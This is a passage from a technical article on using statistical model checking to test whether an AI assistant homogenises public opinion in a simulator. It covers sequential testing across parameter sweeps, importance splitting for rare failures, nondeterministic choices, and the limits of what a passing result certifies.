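With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.12, one news month lowers the variance to 91.8% of its baseline, and the run still passes. If the next month is quiet, the variance recovers to 97.1%. If the question is still in the news, the variance falls to 89.3% and the run fails. With these settings, a run fails exactly when two news months come in a row, which happens in about 2.3% of runs.

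This simulator is simple enough that we can calculate the probability of passing exactly, so we know what to expect from the repeated runs. With a more realistic simulator, we could only estimate that probability from the runs.

| Stubbornness λ | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 | β = 0.12 | β = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.977 | 0.298 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.956 | 0.298 | 0.298 |

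Wald's test, with the same indifference region as before, needs 140 pairs of runs wherever the probability is 1, about 260 where it is 0.977 and about 11 where it is 0.298. It needs the most pairs, about 870 on average, where the probability is 0.956, which is inside the indifference region, and there it returns a fail about one time in six. Testing the whole table takes roughly 2,100 pairs, whereas estimating all twelve probabilities to within 0.01 with the Chernoff-Hoeffding formula would take 221,340.

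The assistant passes at β = 0.05 for all three values of λ. At β = 0.10, it passes if λ is 0.3 or more, but the result for λ = 0.1 is too close to call. At β = 0.20, it passes only if λ is 0.6. As with a calculated baseline, a developer should report the whole range of results.

The table also shows why both settings have to vary together. Starting from λ = 0.3 and β = 0.05, we can raise β to 0.12 or lower λ to 0.1, and the assistant still passes. If we do both, it fails in 70% of runs.

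A set of runs with no failures doesn't show how close the assistant came to failing. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.10, no run can fail, but the variance falls to 90.04% of its baseline if the question stays in the news. The evaluator should therefore record the lowest variance in each run as well as whether the run passed.

Running twelve tests also raises the chance of failing a good assistant at least once, which could be as high as 46%. The chance of a wrong overall pass stays at about 5%, because an assistant that should fail at some setting can pass the whole sweep only if the test at that setting passes it by mistake. The evaluator can reduce the chance of a wrong fail to about 5% by raising the ratio needed for a fail from 19 to 228. An assistant then fails after 14 failures in a row at the start instead of 8, and passes after 143 clean runs instead of 140.

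### Rare outcomes

Ordinary sampling is a poor way to study rare but serious failures. Suppose another property breaks only if the question stays in the news for four months in a row. In our simulator, that happens in about 9 runs in a million. It would take about 300,000 runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000.

Averages can also mislead when they depend on rare outcomes. Budde and colleagues tested a quantity that was almost always zero but very large once in a thousand runs. After 500 runs, the usual 95% confidence interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time. In most of the other cases, the rare outcome had not occurred in any of the 500 runs, so the interval did not reflect it.

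Importance splitting reduces the number of runs needed by dividing the path to a rare event into stages. The evaluator saves the simulations that reach each stage and starts many new runs from there. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) applies the method to statistical model checking, and *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) is a more recent treatment. In our example, about 70% of runs have at least one news month, about 3.3% of those have two in a row at some point, about 2% of those have three in a row, and about 2% of those have four. A few thousand runs are enough to estimate each fraction, and multiplying the four gives about 9 in a million.

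However, the evaluator has to know which stages lead to failure. If the variance could also collapse because two camps suddenly merged, as in the bounded confidence models, splitting on the number of news months would not help find that kind of collapse.

### Choices with no known probability

Some events have no probability that anyone could estimate, such as a campaign group's choice of when to release stories to keep nuclear power in the news. Legay and Delahaye warn that statistical model checking doesn't work on models that mix chance with such choices, because a simulator has to make the choices somehow and the result depends on how it makes them.

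Olarte and colleagues' hybrid model doesn't specify which links are active at each step, so a simulation needs a rule for choosing them, and the results depend on that rule. When they made every set of links equally likely, the estimated probability of consensus within 300 messages was 0.901. It rose to 1.0 when they favoured sets of people whose opinions had a high variance, and to 0.987 when they favoured sets with a large gap between the highest and lowest opinions. If a specification required consensus with probability at least 0.95, the same model would fail under the first rule and pass under the other two.

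One response is to try many rules for making the choices and look for the worst. *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) does this efficiently by testing many candidate rules briefly, dropping those that look less likely to be the worst, and using the remaining runs on the rest. But the earlier *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) warns that the rules that matter may be so rare that sampling never finds them.

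Sometimes a calculation can replace the search. In the nuclear power example, the worst case is the question being in the news every month. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.10, the variance stays above 90% of its baseline even then, so the assistant passes whatever the campaign group does. With β = 0.12, the variance would settle at 88.2%, so the group could make the assistant fail by keeping the question in the news. When the model is simple enough, I would do this calculation before any simulation, because it covers every possible timing of the news.

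### What a pass certifies

Passing the check shows that the property holds in the simulator under the settings the evaluator tried. More runs make that conclusion more certain but can't show that the simulator resembles society.

We assumed in our simulator that a news month is no more likely after another news month than at any other time, but real crises often last for months. If each news month instead has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the probability of passing at λ = 0.3 and β = 0.12 falls from 0.977 to 0.556, although the assistant is unchanged. More runs of the original simulator would not have revealed this drop.

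Some assumptions are easy to check, and evaluators can set those parameters from data before the first run. Newspaper archives show how long nuclear power usually stays in the news after an accident, and the developer's records show how much more often people ask about it in those months.

Stubbornness (λ) is much harder to measure. In the simulator, one news month with β = 0.10 reduces the variance by 8.8% if λ is 0.1 and by 6.9% if λ is 0.3. To tell these apart by comparing a community that has the assistant with one that doesn't, researchers would need to survey about 25,000 people in each. They would need fewer if they followed the same people through several months of news, because each person's earlier answers would serve as a baseline. If the simulator uses language models in place of people, evaluators also have to check that the models' opinions shift about as readily as people's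 do.

The most useful check, suggested earlier for calculated baselines, is to fit λ and β in some communities and test the model's predictions in others. Here evaluators would predict the variance after the next month of news and publish the prediction before surveying anyone. If the variance falls by 7%, as predicted, there is some reason to trust the simulator for the following month. The claim about 60 months would still depend on the model, since a λ that is right for one month of news could be wrong for five years.
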